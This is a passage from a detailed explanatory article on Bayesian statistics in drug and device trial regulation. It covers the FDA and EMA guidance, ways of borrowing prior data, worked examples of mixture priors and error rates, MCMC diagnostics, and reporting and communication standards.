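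Harrell's guarantee does not help here, because the model itself is wrong, not just the prior. Simulating trials of a useless drug under changing conditions would expose the fault, but so would calculating the probability of a correct decision under the same conditions. The example therefore supports realistic simulations more than it supports the 0.025 limit.

Petavy and Rantell (2025) list general requirements for Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials among the points that the regulators and companies drafting E20 found hard to agree on. Bretz, Rantell and Koch, in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, quote the aim of limiting false positive conclusions, with principles that apply to both frequentist and Bayesian methods. That wording leaves room for disagreement because frequentists and Bayesians define "false positive" differently.

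Industry groups also objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones, although they praised the guideline overall, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. Others asked for more examples and for explicit recognition of newer designs such as platform trials, according to the EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline*. The agency was also looking for more examples of Bayesian methods, according to its page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*.

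ICH did not adopt E20 in final form at its June 2026 assembly. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* reports that the assembly finalised a different guideline. There is no sign that the November assembly in Prague adopted E20 either.

### Europe's questions, and a date for the answers

The EMA adopted its concept paper on Bayesian methods on January 19, 2026, a week after the FDA published its draft. The FDA has proposed ways to set a success criterion, while the EMA is still asking what should count as "technical success" in a Bayesian trial.

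Several of the EMA's questions concern the dispute over error rates. The EMA asks what other measure would be acceptable, and what a company would have to show, if the company borrows information and loses control of the Type I error rate. It also asks how reviewers should assess errors on the main and secondary endpoints without frequentist tests. For adaptive trials that use posterior probabilities to decide when to stop, it asks which calculations and simulations would show that the risk of a wrong conclusion is low enough. The EMA does not say that control of the Type I error rate is indispensable, which suggests that it might accept a substitute.

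The *tipping point* analysis in the concept paper could make arguments about priors more manageable. Statisticians work out how optimistic the prior has to be for the trial to succeed. If the new blood pressure trial gives an estimate of 1.5, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the prior mean has to be above 1.27. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the earlier evidence supports a mean that high, rather than agree on the right prior.

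The EMA also considers how people use a Bayesian result later. If a meta-analysis combines the blood pressure drug's earlier trial with the new trial's posterior, which already draws on the earlier data, it counts the earlier patients twice and makes the evidence for the drug look stronger than it is.

The consultation on the concept paper closed on April 30, 2026. According to the EMA's timetable, a drafting group is now writing a reflection paper. The draft should appear in September 2027 for three months of comments, and the final version is due in June 2028.

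The FDA set a deadline of March 13, 2026 for comments to be considered before it started on the final version of its Bayesian draft, according to the Federal Register (2026). Companies often propose borrowing information in rare disease trials, and a separate FDA consultation on statistics for these trials gives some idea of the pressure on the agency. Commenters supported flexibility about trial designs and evidence, and a few asked the FDA to reconsider its focus on randomised trials, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*.

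## How a prior is justified

In the blood pressure example, moving the prior mean from 1 to 2 raised a useless drug's chance of passing from 3.8% to 22%. A company therefore has to explain where its prior came from, and the FDA generally wants more justification for a prior that uses outside information.

### Priors with little information

Statisticians use a *noninformative* prior when they want to add no outside information. The data from a large trial usually outweigh it, but the choice between two such priors can determine the result of a small trial.

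Suppose eight patients take a drug and four respond, and the trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the response rate exceeds 20% is at least 0.975. The trial succeeds under a prior that treats every response rate as equally likely, which gives 0.980, but fails under one that treats every value of the log-odds as equally likely, which gives 0.967. Both priors are standard ways to express ignorance. The first acts like two extra patients, one who responded and one who didn't, which Ji calls "pseudo-counts". Here they add two patients to eight, but they would hardly matter in a trial of 800.

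The FDA warns that a prior that looks neutral on one scale can unintentionally favor some values on another. The EMA lists the choice of scale among the topics for its future paper.

A noninformative prior can also cause problems in a larger trial if the data contain little information about one quantity, such as how much a drug's effect varies between hospitals. The prior may then give substantial weight to values that everyone knows are unlikely. A *minimally informative* prior avoids this by using general knowledge, such as how much blood pressure can plausibly change. At the EMA workshop, industry statisticians described a trial design for about 50 patients with an extremely rare disease, in which weak priors of this kind helped the computation converge.

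### Sceptical priors

A *sceptical* prior gives little probability to large benefits. Suppose several related drugs have failed, so doctors think the new one has only about a 1 in 40 chance of lowering blood pressure by more than 4 mmHg. A normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 mmHg expresses this view. If the trial then shows a fall of 6 mmHg, with a standard error of 2 mmHg, the posterior mean is a fall of only 3 mmHg.

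The FDA suggests sceptical priors for cases like this, and for drugs that can offer only a small improvement on an existing treatment. It adds that such priors have not been standard practice in drug development, which is unsurprising because a company gains little by proposing a prior that makes its own drug less likely to pass.

### Finding the evidence

An *informative* prior borrows information from outside the trial. The FDA wants the company to explain why the information is relevant and whether a trial without borrowing would be feasible. Most proposals so far have concerned children or rare diseases.

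The company starts by searching for all relevant evidence, including evidence against the drug. Suppose three earlier trials of equal size gave estimates of 2, 0.5 and −0.5 standard errors. A prior that uses only the first trial has a mean of 2, but one that pools all three has a mean of 0.67. The company should therefore set its criteria for including studies before it searches. The FDA also sees an advantage in choosing the borrowing method before the company knows the results of the trials it will borrow from.

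The next step is to judge the quality and relevance of each source. Trials designed for regulators usually have good enough data, while health records may need more checking. An old trial may be less relevant because care has changed or doctors measured the outcome differently. The FDA prefers data on individual patients to published averages because statisticians can use individual data to adjust for differences such as age.

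Borrowing the comparison between drug and placebo from an old trial usually requires weaker assumptions than borrowing its placebo results alone. If better care has raised the response rate on placebo from 30% to 40%, comparing patients who take a useless drug today with the old placebo group makes the drug look ten percentage points better than placebo. The comparison within the old trial avoids this error because both groups received the same care.

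For some rare diseases, the search for prior data may find almost nothing. Heikkinen, Nighah and Sluth, who work for the drug company Lundbeck, report in *Solving the Challenge of Limited Data* that European regulators want to know where prior data for these diseases can come from. The three favour wider use of Bayesian methods, but they don't have a general answer either.

### Combining several trials

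To combine sources, statisticians need an assumption about how the sources are related. A common one is *exchangeability*, applied here to treatment effects rather than patients. Effects are exchangeable if, before seeing any data, statisticians have no reason to expect a larger effect in one trial or group than in another. The FDA gives the counterexample of a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule, which should work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule. The company can include that known difference in the model and treat the remaining differences as exchangeable.

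A *hierarchical model* turns this assumption into a calculation. The true effect θᵢ in each group comes from a common distribution, and the observed effect xᵢ varies around it by chance:

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²),  xᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, s²)

Here N means a normal distribution with the given mean and variance, μ is the average effect, τ is the standard deviation of true effects between groups, and *s* is the standard error in each group. If μ has a flat prior and τ is known, the estimate for a group is

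(τ² × xᵢ + s² × x̄) / (τ² + s²)

where x̄ is the average of the observed effects. Suppose a drug has observed effects of 3, 3, 2 and 0 in four types of epilepsy, and τ and *s* are both 1. The average is 2, so the estimates become 2.5, 2.5, 2 and 1. This is an improvement if the differences were mostly chance. But if the drug really does nothing in the fourth type, the model has given it an effect there that it doesn't have.

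At the EMA workshop, Björn Bornkamp and John McMurray reported that models of this kind predicted subgroup results in phase 3 trials better than the usual separate analyses did. This is good evidence that the models predict better on average, but it doesn't show that the estimate for any one unusual subgroup is right.

The *meta-analytic predictive prior* applies the same model to earlier trials and predicts the effect in the next one:

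p(θ_new | earlier data) = ∫∫ N(θ_new; μ, τ²) p(μ, τ | earlier data) dμ dτ

The double integral averages the prediction over the possible values of μ and τ. If τ is known and there are *k* earlier trials, each with a standard error of 1, the prior's variance is τ² + (1 + τ²)/k. More trials reduce the second term but not τ², the real variation between trials.

The *effective sample size* expresses this as a number of patients. For a normal prior it is

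effective sample size = patient variance / prior variance

For a comparison of two groups, the patient variance is the variance of an estimate from one patient per group. If the blood pressure trial has 100 patients per group and its standard error is 1 unit, the patient variance is 100. Four earlier trials of that size then give these priors:

| Variation between trials (τ) | Standard deviation of the prior | Effective sample size, per group |
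| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 178 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 67 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 19 |

The 400 earlier patients per group count fully only if the trials don't really differ. The weakness of the method is that a few trials say little about τ. Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, note that two earlier trials are too few to estimate it without a very strong prior. The company would then be choosing between 400 patients and 19 largely by assumption. (Readers should also check how a paper defines τ. *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026) equates a very large τ with complete pooling, which is the reverse of its meaning here.)

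### Discounting

Good evidence from one population may produce too strong a prior for another. In an asthma trial that Fauvel and colleagues use as an example, the drug mepolizumab roughly halved the rate of attacks in 551 adults. The estimated reduction in 25 adolescents was about a third, with a standard error more than five times as large on the log scale. If statisticians combined the two groups at full weight, the adults would supply 97% of the information. The FDA often considers it more reasonable to give the adult data less weight by centring the prior on a similar benefit but making it wider.

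The *power prior* does this by raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power γ between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | earlier data)^γ × π₀(θ)

L is the likelihood and π₀ is the prior from before the earlier trial, which is usually flat. For normal data, the resulting prior keeps the earlier estimate as its mean but divides the variance by γ. If γ is 0.25, an earlier trial of 100 patients per group counts as 25 per group.

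Power priors are simple, but their discount is *static*: it stays the same whatever the new trial finds. If the earlier estimate was 2 and the new one is −2, this prior still pulls the result up to −1.2. The FDA calls this *prior-data conflict*, which it defines as data that are notably inconsistent with the prior. It notes that *dynamic* methods, which borrow less when old and new results disagree, can protect against such conflict but require the company to make more choices.

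The *robust mixture prior* is a popular dynamic method. It combines an informative prior with a vague one:

prior(θ) = w × informative(θ) + (1 − w) × vague(θ)

The weight *w* is the prior probability that the earlier evidence applies to the new trial. The informative part can come from a single trial or from a meta-analytic predictive prior. After the trial, Bayes' theorem updates the weight:

new w = w × m₁ / (w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂)

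Here m₁ and m₂ are the marginal likelihoods of the new result under the informative and vague parts.

### A mixture prior in the blood pressure trial

Suppose the company gives half the weight to an informative normal prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and half to a vague normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. If the new trial's observed effect is 2, the marginal likelihoods are 0.282 and 0.039, so the weight on the informative prior rises to 0.282 / (0.282 + 0.039) = 0.88. If the observed effect is −2, the marginal likelihoods are 0.005 and 0.039, and the weight on the informative prior falls to 0.12.

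| Observed effect | Weight of the informative part | Estimate with the mixture | Estimate with the informative part alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.43 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −1.75 | 0 |

The mixture prior works well when the new trial's data conflict severely with the prior's informative part. In the last row, using the informative part alone would remove the harm observed in the new trial from the estimate, while the mixture keeps most of it.

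The mixture prior helps much less when the conflict is moderate. If the new trial shows no effect, the informative part still has a weight of 0.72, so the mixture gives an estimated fall of 1.4 mmHg and an 80% probability that the drug works. With a success threshold of 0.975, an ineffective drug would pass about 11% of the time. That is half the 22% rate for the informative part alone, but more than four times the conventional limit.

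The protection is also weakest in small trials, where companies most want to borrow. If the new trial had only 25 patients per group, its standard error would be twice as large. An observed effect of −2 would then lower the weight on the informative component only from 0.50 to 0.48, because a trial that small could easily give that result by chance. A mixture also cannot detect a flaw that the old and new trials share, since their results may agree.

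Making the vague part even vaguer increases borrowing, although it looks cautious. If its standard deviation were 100 instead of 10, an observed effect of −2 would leave the informative part with a weight of 0.56. At 1,000, the weight would be 0.93. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, identify this as Lindley's paradox, which also made very wide priors count against the blood marker earlier. A common remedy is to give the vague part as much information as one patient per group would provide, which in this trial means a standard deviation of 10.

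Weru and colleagues found that the weight and the vague part's centre, width and shape all strongly affected error rates and estimates. They also warn that the posterior can have two peaks, one near the old result and one near the new. An average between the peaks may describe neither result, and the conflict between them is still unresolved.

### How much the prior counts

The FDA asks companies to report the prior's influence, for example by giving the estimate from the prior alone and the prior's effective sample size. The effective sample size can exceed the number of patients who supplied the data. If the variance in blood pressure among children is twice that among adults, a prior from 100 adults per group has an effective sample size of 200 children per group. The prior can therefore look stronger when the two populations differ more.

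For a mixture, the effective sample size also depends on the new result. One way to calculate it is to compare the posterior's width with the width it would have without borrowing. By this measure, the mixture in the example adds 79 patients per group if the observed effect is 2, and 20 if it is 0. If the observed effect is −2, the mixture subtracts 25, because the conflict between the prior and the data makes the posterior wider. A single number in the protocol would not show this variation, so the FDA recommends reporting the effective sample size across the plausible range of results, along with its mean and maximum, and recalculating it after the trial.

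Some statisticians have proposed measuring a prior's influence by how much it raises the Type I error rate. The FDA recommends against this for two reasons. First, borrowing assumes that the earlier evidence is relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge a prior that favors a benefit by how it performs when there is none. Second, dynamic borrowing methods borrow less when the observed effect is near zero, so the error rate is an incomplete measure of their influence.

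Two priors can have the same Type I error rate but influence the estimate very differently. For example, a power prior with γ = 0.64 and a mixture prior both have a Type I error rate of about 11%, but if the observed effect is −2, the power prior gives an estimate of −0.4 and the mixture prior gives −1.75.

The first reason is less convincing. The informative prior with mean 2 still leaves a 2.3% probability of no benefit, and one purpose of the new trial is to find out whether there is a benefit. The error rate is a poor measure of borrowing, but it is still useful for assessing what happens if the borrowed evidence is wrong.

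When a trial borrows only placebo results, its Type I error rate depends on how well today's patients do on placebo. The rate can be below the usual limit if they do about as well as the earlier patients did. Viele's *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* (November 2026) argues that a regulator who wants fewer false positive conclusions may therefore prefer borrowing in such trials. The argument depends on which placebo results are likely, so the company would need good evidence about current care. Viele works for Berry Consultants, which designs Bayesian trials.

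### Bias and coverage in simulations

Borrowing makes an estimate more precise but biases it if the old and new populations differ. Suppose the company uses the prior with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 at full weight. If the true effect in the new population is 2, the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.25, and 95% credible intervals contain the true effect 99% of the time. If the true effect is 0, the average squared error rises to 1.25, and the intervals contain the true effect 78% of the time. Borrowing reduces the average squared error only if the true effect is within about 1.7 standard errors, or 3.5 mmHg, of the earlier estimate.

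Fauvel and colleagues compared about a dozen ways of borrowing in simulated trials modelled on six real drugs. Most of these cases involved borrowing adult results for a trial in children, which ranged from a sixth of the size of the adult data to the same size. Borrowing usually raised both power and the Type I error rate. When they compared each method with an ordinary test that had the same Type I error rate, the differences in power were mostly small, and some dynamic methods did noticeably worse.

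The benefit of borrowing was in estimation, where it reduced the squared error when adults and children responded alike. Larger differences between them reduced this benefit and could substantially lower coverage. The best compromise came from *commensurate priors*, which widen the uncertainty around the earlier evidence to allow for a difference between the populations and use the new data to estimate its size. They worked well only with a suitable prior for the size of the difference. The static power prior also did well at comparable error rates, which is a reason not to assume that dynamic methods are always better. The worst performance often came from testing whether the old and new results differed and then pooling them completely or not at all.

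No method was best on every measure. The researchers chose the treatment effects and differences used in the simulations, so the results can show how much worse a method performs when children respond differently, but not how often that happens.

### Asking experts

Someone still has to choose γ or *w*. At the EMA workshop, James Travis of the FDA said the degree of borrowing was the hardest thing to determine. One approach is *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for turning specialists' opinions into probabilities. For example, the statisticians for the DINAMO diabetes trial used it to set the weights in their mixture priors.

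The FDA says that a formal exercise to elicit a prior from experts may help, but asks companies to specify the procedure in advance and to consult the agency about its scope and usefulness before starting. The EMA's concept paper does not list expert elicitation as a separate topic, though the agency plans to discuss how companies construct and justify priors.

Caution about priors based on expert opinion is reasonable. Ten specialists who have read the same three papers do not provide ten independent opinions, and the company usually chooses whom to ask. Doctors are also not used to estimating a mixture weight, such as the probability that adult results apply to children, and few could say whether it is 0.5 or 0.6.

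The tipping point analysis described earlier can make the question easier to answer. If the new blood pressure trial has an observed effect of 1.5, the mixture reaches a posterior probability of 0.975 as long as the informative part has a prior weight of at least 0.26. The experts then need to agree only on whether the earlier trial has more than about a one-in-four chance of applying.

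## What a submission must show, and how it is explained

A reviewer who accepts a company's reasons for its prior still has to check that the company used that prior, that the computation worked, and that the result doesn't depend on one convenient choice. Clinical assessors, the regulator's staff who weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, then need a usable explanation of the result.

### What goes in the file

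The FDA's Bayesian draft describes the file in two parts, one for the design stage and one for the finished trial:

| | Before the trial | After the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | Exact formula, reasons, and every source used or excluded | Results under other reasonable priors; any prior-data conflict |
| Success criterion | Both thresholds, with reasons, for each planned analysis | Whether the trial met them |
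| Design | Simulation report with code; comparison with simpler designs | Any sampling settings that differed from the plan |
| Model | Likelihood and its assumptions | Predictions compared with the observed data |
| Computation | Planned settings, and what to do if sampling fails | Diagnostics, code, software version and random seeds |

With the simulation code, reviewers can change an assumption and see how the error rates change. They should also check the number of simulated trials. If 25 of 1,000 simulated trials of a useless drug succeed, the estimated Type I error rate is 2.5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7% to 3.7%. With 100,000 simulated trials and the same estimate, the interval would be about 2.4% to 2.6%.

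The comparison with simpler designs can work against a company. In the blood pressure example, a conventional trial could match the power achieved using the prior with a mean of 1 by enrolling about 15 more patients per group, and its Type I error rate would stay at 0.025. If the company can find those patients, the case for borrowing is weak.

After the trial, the company should describe the whole posterior distribution of the effect. A 98% probability of a benefit could mean that the drug lowers blood pressure by 1 mmHg, give or take 1, or by 10 mmHg, give or take 10. Doctors would use those two drugs very differently.

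Europe has no equivalent list yet. In its concept paper, the EMA is still asking how much of this information belongs in the application and how much in the trial's protocol. Regulators at the EMA's workshop said they expected a clear rationale for the model, a justified prior, sensitivity analyses and reproducible code.

### Drawing from a posterior

The examples so far needed only algebra. Realistic models may have dozens of unknown quantities, and nobody can calculate their posterior exactly. Statisticians usually approximate it by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), in which a computer moves randomly through the possible values and visits the more probable ones more often.

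The ten-patient trial with five responders shows how the simplest version works:

1. The computer starts at some response rate, such as 50%.
2. It proposes another rate at random, such as 70%.
3. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each rate and divides the new result by the old one. With a uniform prior, this gives (0.7⁵ × 0.3⁵) / (0.5⁵ × 0.5⁵) = 0.42.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, it moves to the new rate. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, here 42%, and if it doesn't move, it records the old rate again.
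5. It repeats this thousands of times.

The recorded values, called draws, form a *chain*. In the long run, the middle 95% of them will lie between about 23% and 77%, the same credible interval found earlier with algebra. The method avoids calculating the overall probability of the data, the hardest part of Bayes' theorem, because it cancels out in step 3.

### How the sampling fails

A chain that starts at an implausible value, such as a response rate of 1%, takes a while to reach plausible values, so statisticians discard the early draws, which they call the *warm-up* or burn-in. If the warm-up is too short, the arbitrary starting point affects the answer.

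A chain can also miss part of the posterior. Suppose a mixture prior conflicts with the data and produces a posterior with two peaks, each with a standard deviation of 1. The peak at an effect of 4 holds 90% of the probability, and the peak at zero holds the other 10%. The correct posterior probability of a benefit is 0.95, so a trial that needs 0.975 has failed. If the chain never finds the smaller peak, the computed probability will be more than 0.999, and the trial will appear to have passed.

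This is why statisticians run several chains from different starting points. A common convergence statistic, R̂ ("R-hat"), compares them. For long chains it is roughly

R̂ = √((W + B) / W)

where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' averages. If two of four chains are stuck at zero and two at 4, W is 1, B is 5.3 and R̂ is 2.5. Statisticians usually want it below about 1.01. Pooling the stuck chains would not help, since half the draws would come from a peak that should supply a tenth of them. But if all four chains had found only the larger peak, R̂ would be close to 1. A bad value shows that the sampling failed, while a good one doesn't prove that it worked.

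Consecutive draws also resemble each other, so 10,000 draws contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.9 and fades steadily with distance, they are worth about 10,000 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) = 526 *effective draws*. (Software usually labels this number "effective sample size", but it has nothing to do with the patients that a prior is worth.)

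Too few effective draws can change the verdict. Suppose the true posterior probability is 0.973, just under the threshold of 0.975. With 526 effective draws, the estimate would still pass nearly four times in ten, depending on the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. A company could keep trying seeds until one gave a pass. With 100,000 effective draws, a false pass would be very rare.

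The FDA wants the seeds so that its staff can reproduce the result. Reproducing it with the same seed only confirms what the company's program did, so reviewers should also try a few other seeds.

For complex models, the FDA may expect a test of the computation on simulated data. Statisticians can draw a true effect from the prior, simulate a trial with that effect, run the analysis and repeat. If the program is correct, its 95% credible intervals will contain the true effect in about 95% of the simulated trials. This test can expose programming errors and bad sampling, but not a badly chosen prior.

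### How sceptical must a reader be?

The earlier tipping point analyses measured how much optimism a disappointing trial needed to pass. The same method can show how much scepticism would overturn a success.

Suppose the blood pressure trial passes with a flat prior. A sceptic has a prior centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of τ standard errors. If the trial's estimate is *x* standard errors, the sceptic also reaches a 0.975 probability of a benefit only when

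τ² / (1 + τ²) > (1.96 / x)²

To make τ easier to judge, the table converts it into the fall in blood pressure that the sceptic at the tipping point gave a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding:

| Fall observed in the trial | Fall that the sceptic gave a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding |
| --- | --- |
| 4.2 mmHg | 10.2 mmHg |
| 5 mmHg | 5.0 mmHg |
| 7 mmHg | 2.6 mmHg |

The result in the top row should not convince anyone who thought beforehand, as most doctors would, that a fall of more than 10 mmHg was very unlikely. The result in the bottom row would persuade even the doctors in the earlier example, who gave a fall of more than 4 mmHg a 1 in 40 chance.

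When a trial borrows outside evidence, statisticians can vary the weight given to that evidence. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* does this for the mepolizumab asthma trial described earlier. The results from the 25 adolescents alone were compatible with anything from an 83% lower rate of attacks to a rate more than two and a half times as high. With a mixture prior, the analysis shows a clear benefit only if the adult results are given an initial weight of about 0.7 or more. A reviewer then has to decide whether the adult results are at least that likely to apply to adolescents.

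It is better to ask doctors for that weight before the trial, because afterwards they may know which answer helps the drug. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ODYSSEY trial of an HIV drug in children did this with 13 paediatricians.

A tipping point can also mislead if the analysis varies only one choice. In the earlier blood pressure example, the mixture prior needed a weight of at least 0.26 on the informative part, assuming the vague part had a standard deviation of 20 mmHg. With a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, the required weight would be 0.66, and with 200 mmHg it would be only 0.03. A company that reported only the 0.03 would make its result look almost independent of the earlier trial.

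### What publication standards require

Doctors and outside statisticians usually see a journal article instead of the regulatory submission. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, covers articles about prediction models, with or without machine learning. It calls for a confidence interval with every performance estimate, including those for key subgroups, but has no item on the uncertainty of a prediction for an individual patient.

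PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging studies of prediction models. Its users answer 16 questions about how the researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions about uncertainty mainly cover whether the study was large enough and whether the researchers allowed for overfitting and checked the calibration of predictions. A weak study can get a bad rating even if the article reporting it follows TRIPOD+AI perfectly.

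Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked 152 articles on machine-learning prediction models from 2018 and 2019 against the original TRIPOD checklist. The median article reported 39% of the items, and only about 6% of articles fully reported the model's performance. The same group used the original PROBAST to rate the analyses and found 87% at high risk of bias. The articles predate the AI versions of TRIPOD and PROBAST, so they can't show whether the new versions help.

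*A tutorial on the what, why, and how of Bayesian analysis* lists the seven items of ROBUST, the shortest reporting guideline for Bayesian analyses. Under ROBUST, researchers should specify the prior, justify it and test other priors. They should also describe the statistical model and the technique used to compute the results, and report a central estimate with a standard deviation or credible interval. The longer list in Kruschke's (2021) *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* also covers convergence, effective draws and reproducible code, and is closer to the file the FDA asks for.

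Weru and colleagues applied ROBUST to 37 phase 2 trials that borrowed information:

| Item | Trials that reported it |
| --- | --- |
| Statistical model | 35 |
| Central estimate | 29 |
| Reasons for the prior | 27 |
| Standard deviation or credible interval | 27 |
| The prior itself | 21 |
| Results under other priors | 11 |
| Technique for computing the results | 8 |

At least six articles justified a prior without fully specifying it, so readers could not repeat the analysis. Twelve trials reduced the weight of outside data by a fixed amount, but only four reported how that amount was chosen. Regulators may have received more detail than the journals published, and phase 2 trials face less scrutiny than trials that support approval. Still, many research teams evidently do not routinely write down what the FDA now wants to see.

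### Explaining the analysis to assessors

Statistical reviewers must explain their conclusions to colleagues who may never have used a prior. Van de Ven (2025) notes in *EU Concept Paper on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* that Bayesian methods take longer to assess and to explain to clinical assessors. At the same workshop, the EMA's Peter Arlett warned that doctors, regulators and the public may see these methods as less transparent and therefore trust them less.

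*Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* recommends explaining a design with plots and by analysing several hypothetical outcomes before the trial. Statisticians can plot the prior next to the posterior, or plot the result against the reader's prior belief, which shows a tipping point analysis as a single curve. If a drug passes in one of the hypothetical analyses despite poor results in the new patients, a clinical assessor can object while the company can still change the prior.

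Industry statisticians are planning something similar for regulators. EFSPI's *Charter*, dated June 2026, proposes a webinar with "no equations", a two-page primer, and a mock Bayesian submission in 2027. The mock submission is likely to be the most useful, because reviewers could practise finding faults in a complete file.

### Are posterior probabilities easier to understand?

Advocates of Bayesian methods often say that doctors find posterior probabilities easier to interpret than p-values. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment has no effect. Doctors often misread it. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes a quiz that asked 246 US physicians what a p-value below 0.05 proves about a drug. The correct answer was that it proves none of the listed statements, which included "the drug probably has some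 effect", and more than 90% of the physicians got it wrong. *Is the p-value properly interpreted by critical care professionals* also found that insufficient knowledge of p-values was common in that group.

Doctors may not notice the problem. In *Clinicians’ Perceived Understanding of Biostatistical Results in the Medical Literature*, 79% of 201 clinicians were completely confident they could interpret p-values. That survey didn't test whether they could, but the quiz suggests that many were mistaken.

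Confidence intervals are often misread too. In 2014, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues gave 120 psychology researchers six false statements about a confidence interval, and on average the researchers accepted more than three. One of the six was that the true value had a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which would have been correct for a credible interval.

Bayesian results have a logical advantage. *Bayesian interpretation of p values in clinical trials* notes that students sometimes mistake p-values for posterior probabilities, which suggests that they wanted posterior probabilities.

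There is much less evidence that doctors understand posterior probabilities correctly or make better decisions with them. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Bray and colleagues, which suggests that clinicians may find Bayesian results more useful than non-Bayesian ones when both are explained accurately. This does not show that clinicians interpret the results correctly. Efthimiou and colleagues did not test understanding, and they suggest a trial that randomises clinicians and patients to different ways of presenting results.

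Their reanalysis of published trials uses posterior probabilities to estimate how likely a benefit of a given size is, which a p-value for "no effect" can't do. For example, adding cetuximab to chemotherapy for bowel cancer reduced the death rate by an estimated 12%, with a p-value of 0.04. The posterior probability of any benefit was 98%, but the probability of a reduction of at least 20% was only 8%. Since the drug also caused more side effects, the probability of that larger benefit matters more to a patient.

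The same reanalysis shows a danger of reporting Bayesian probabilities, which can sound far more convincing than "not significant" without adding any evidence. A trial of the leukaemia drug blinatumomab narrowly missed conventional significance, and the researchers calculated a 96% probability that the drug was better than chemotherapy. Because they used a flat prior, this probability is just one minus half the usual two-sided p-value. It falls to 90% under a sceptical prior that gives 95% probability to effects between a 32% reduction and a 48% increase in the event rate.

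Readers may also forget that the result depends on the prior. In the earlier example, where one in ten drugs works, 22% of the trials that succeeded with a flat prior were of drugs that don't work, even though the calculated probability of a benefit was at least 97.5% in each.

Efthimiou and colleagues warn of another misreading. A 97% probability that a drug works better on average does not mean that each patient has a 97% chance of benefiting. If the drug lowers the risk of death from 10% to 8%, it prevents only about two deaths for every 100 patients who take it. The researchers recommend including the words "on average", which is sensible but may not be enough to prevent the misreading.

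Posterior probabilities are therefore easier to state correctly than p-values, but the claim that doctors understand them better is still mostly untested.

### Bayesian estimates in product information

A misunderstanding can do the most harm in the product information, which doctors use when they prescribe. Regulators at the EMA workshop worried about incorrect claims in the product information and wanted to separate formal claims from reliable supporting information. They acknowledged that they lack clear standards for when supporting evidence is reliable enough. Van de Ven also asks how the product information should report an effect that borrowing may have biased.

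The most concrete proposal at the workshop was to add *shrinkage* estimates for subgroups. These come from the hierarchical models described earlier, which pull each group's result towards the average. Speakers acknowledged that the word is confusing, since a doctor could think the drug's effect had shrunk. The FDA already publishes some of these estimates in its Drug Trials Snapshots, which are public summaries of trials.

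The drug tested in four types of epilepsy shows why the wording matters. In the fourth type, the observed effect was zero, with a 95% interval from −2 to 2 standard errors. The shrinkage estimate was 1, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, and the probability of a benefit rose from 50% to 90%, entirely because of data from patients with the other types. The workshop speakers proposed printing shrinkage estimates alongside the ordinary ones. A doctor treating the fourth type would need both, with a sentence explaining that the shrinkage estimate assumes the four types respond similarly.

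## Bayesian submissions that were accepted, disputed or refused

The FDA accepted Bayesian device trials years before it relied on a Bayesian drug trial that borrowed earlier data. The device trials raised many of the questions that later came up with drugs.

### Devices

The FDA finalized its guidance on Bayesian device trials in February 2010, almost 16 years before it issued a draft for drugs. Its reviewers already had practical experience with such trials. In 2007, two FDA statisticians, Gene Pennello and Laura Thompson, wrote about reviewing Bayesian trials of devices for treatment and for diagnosis. They covered the design, monitoring and final analysis, and published computer code.

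Devices suit borrowing partly because manufacturers soon replace each version with a new one. A company may bring out a slightly altered heart stent after a few years, and a large trial of it might finish just as the next version is nearly ready. But the company already has data on the old version that it can borrow. The guidance adds that devices mostly act physically and in one part of the body, so the effect of a small change is often predictable. A small change to a drug molecule can alter its effects throughout the body.

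Small changes to a device can be dangerous. In the late 1970s, the makers of the Björk-Shiley heart valve altered its shape to improve blood flow. A strut in the new version broke in hundreds of patients, many of whom died. A prior based on the older valve would have made the new one look safer than it was.

The guidance allows a trial with good prior information to have a Type I error rate above the usual limit, which is still controversial for drugs. How far above depends mainly on the FDA's confidence in that information. The guidance also recommends that the prior probability of the company's claim stay below the probability that the trial has to reach. The blood pressure prior with a mean of 2 would not meet this recommendation.

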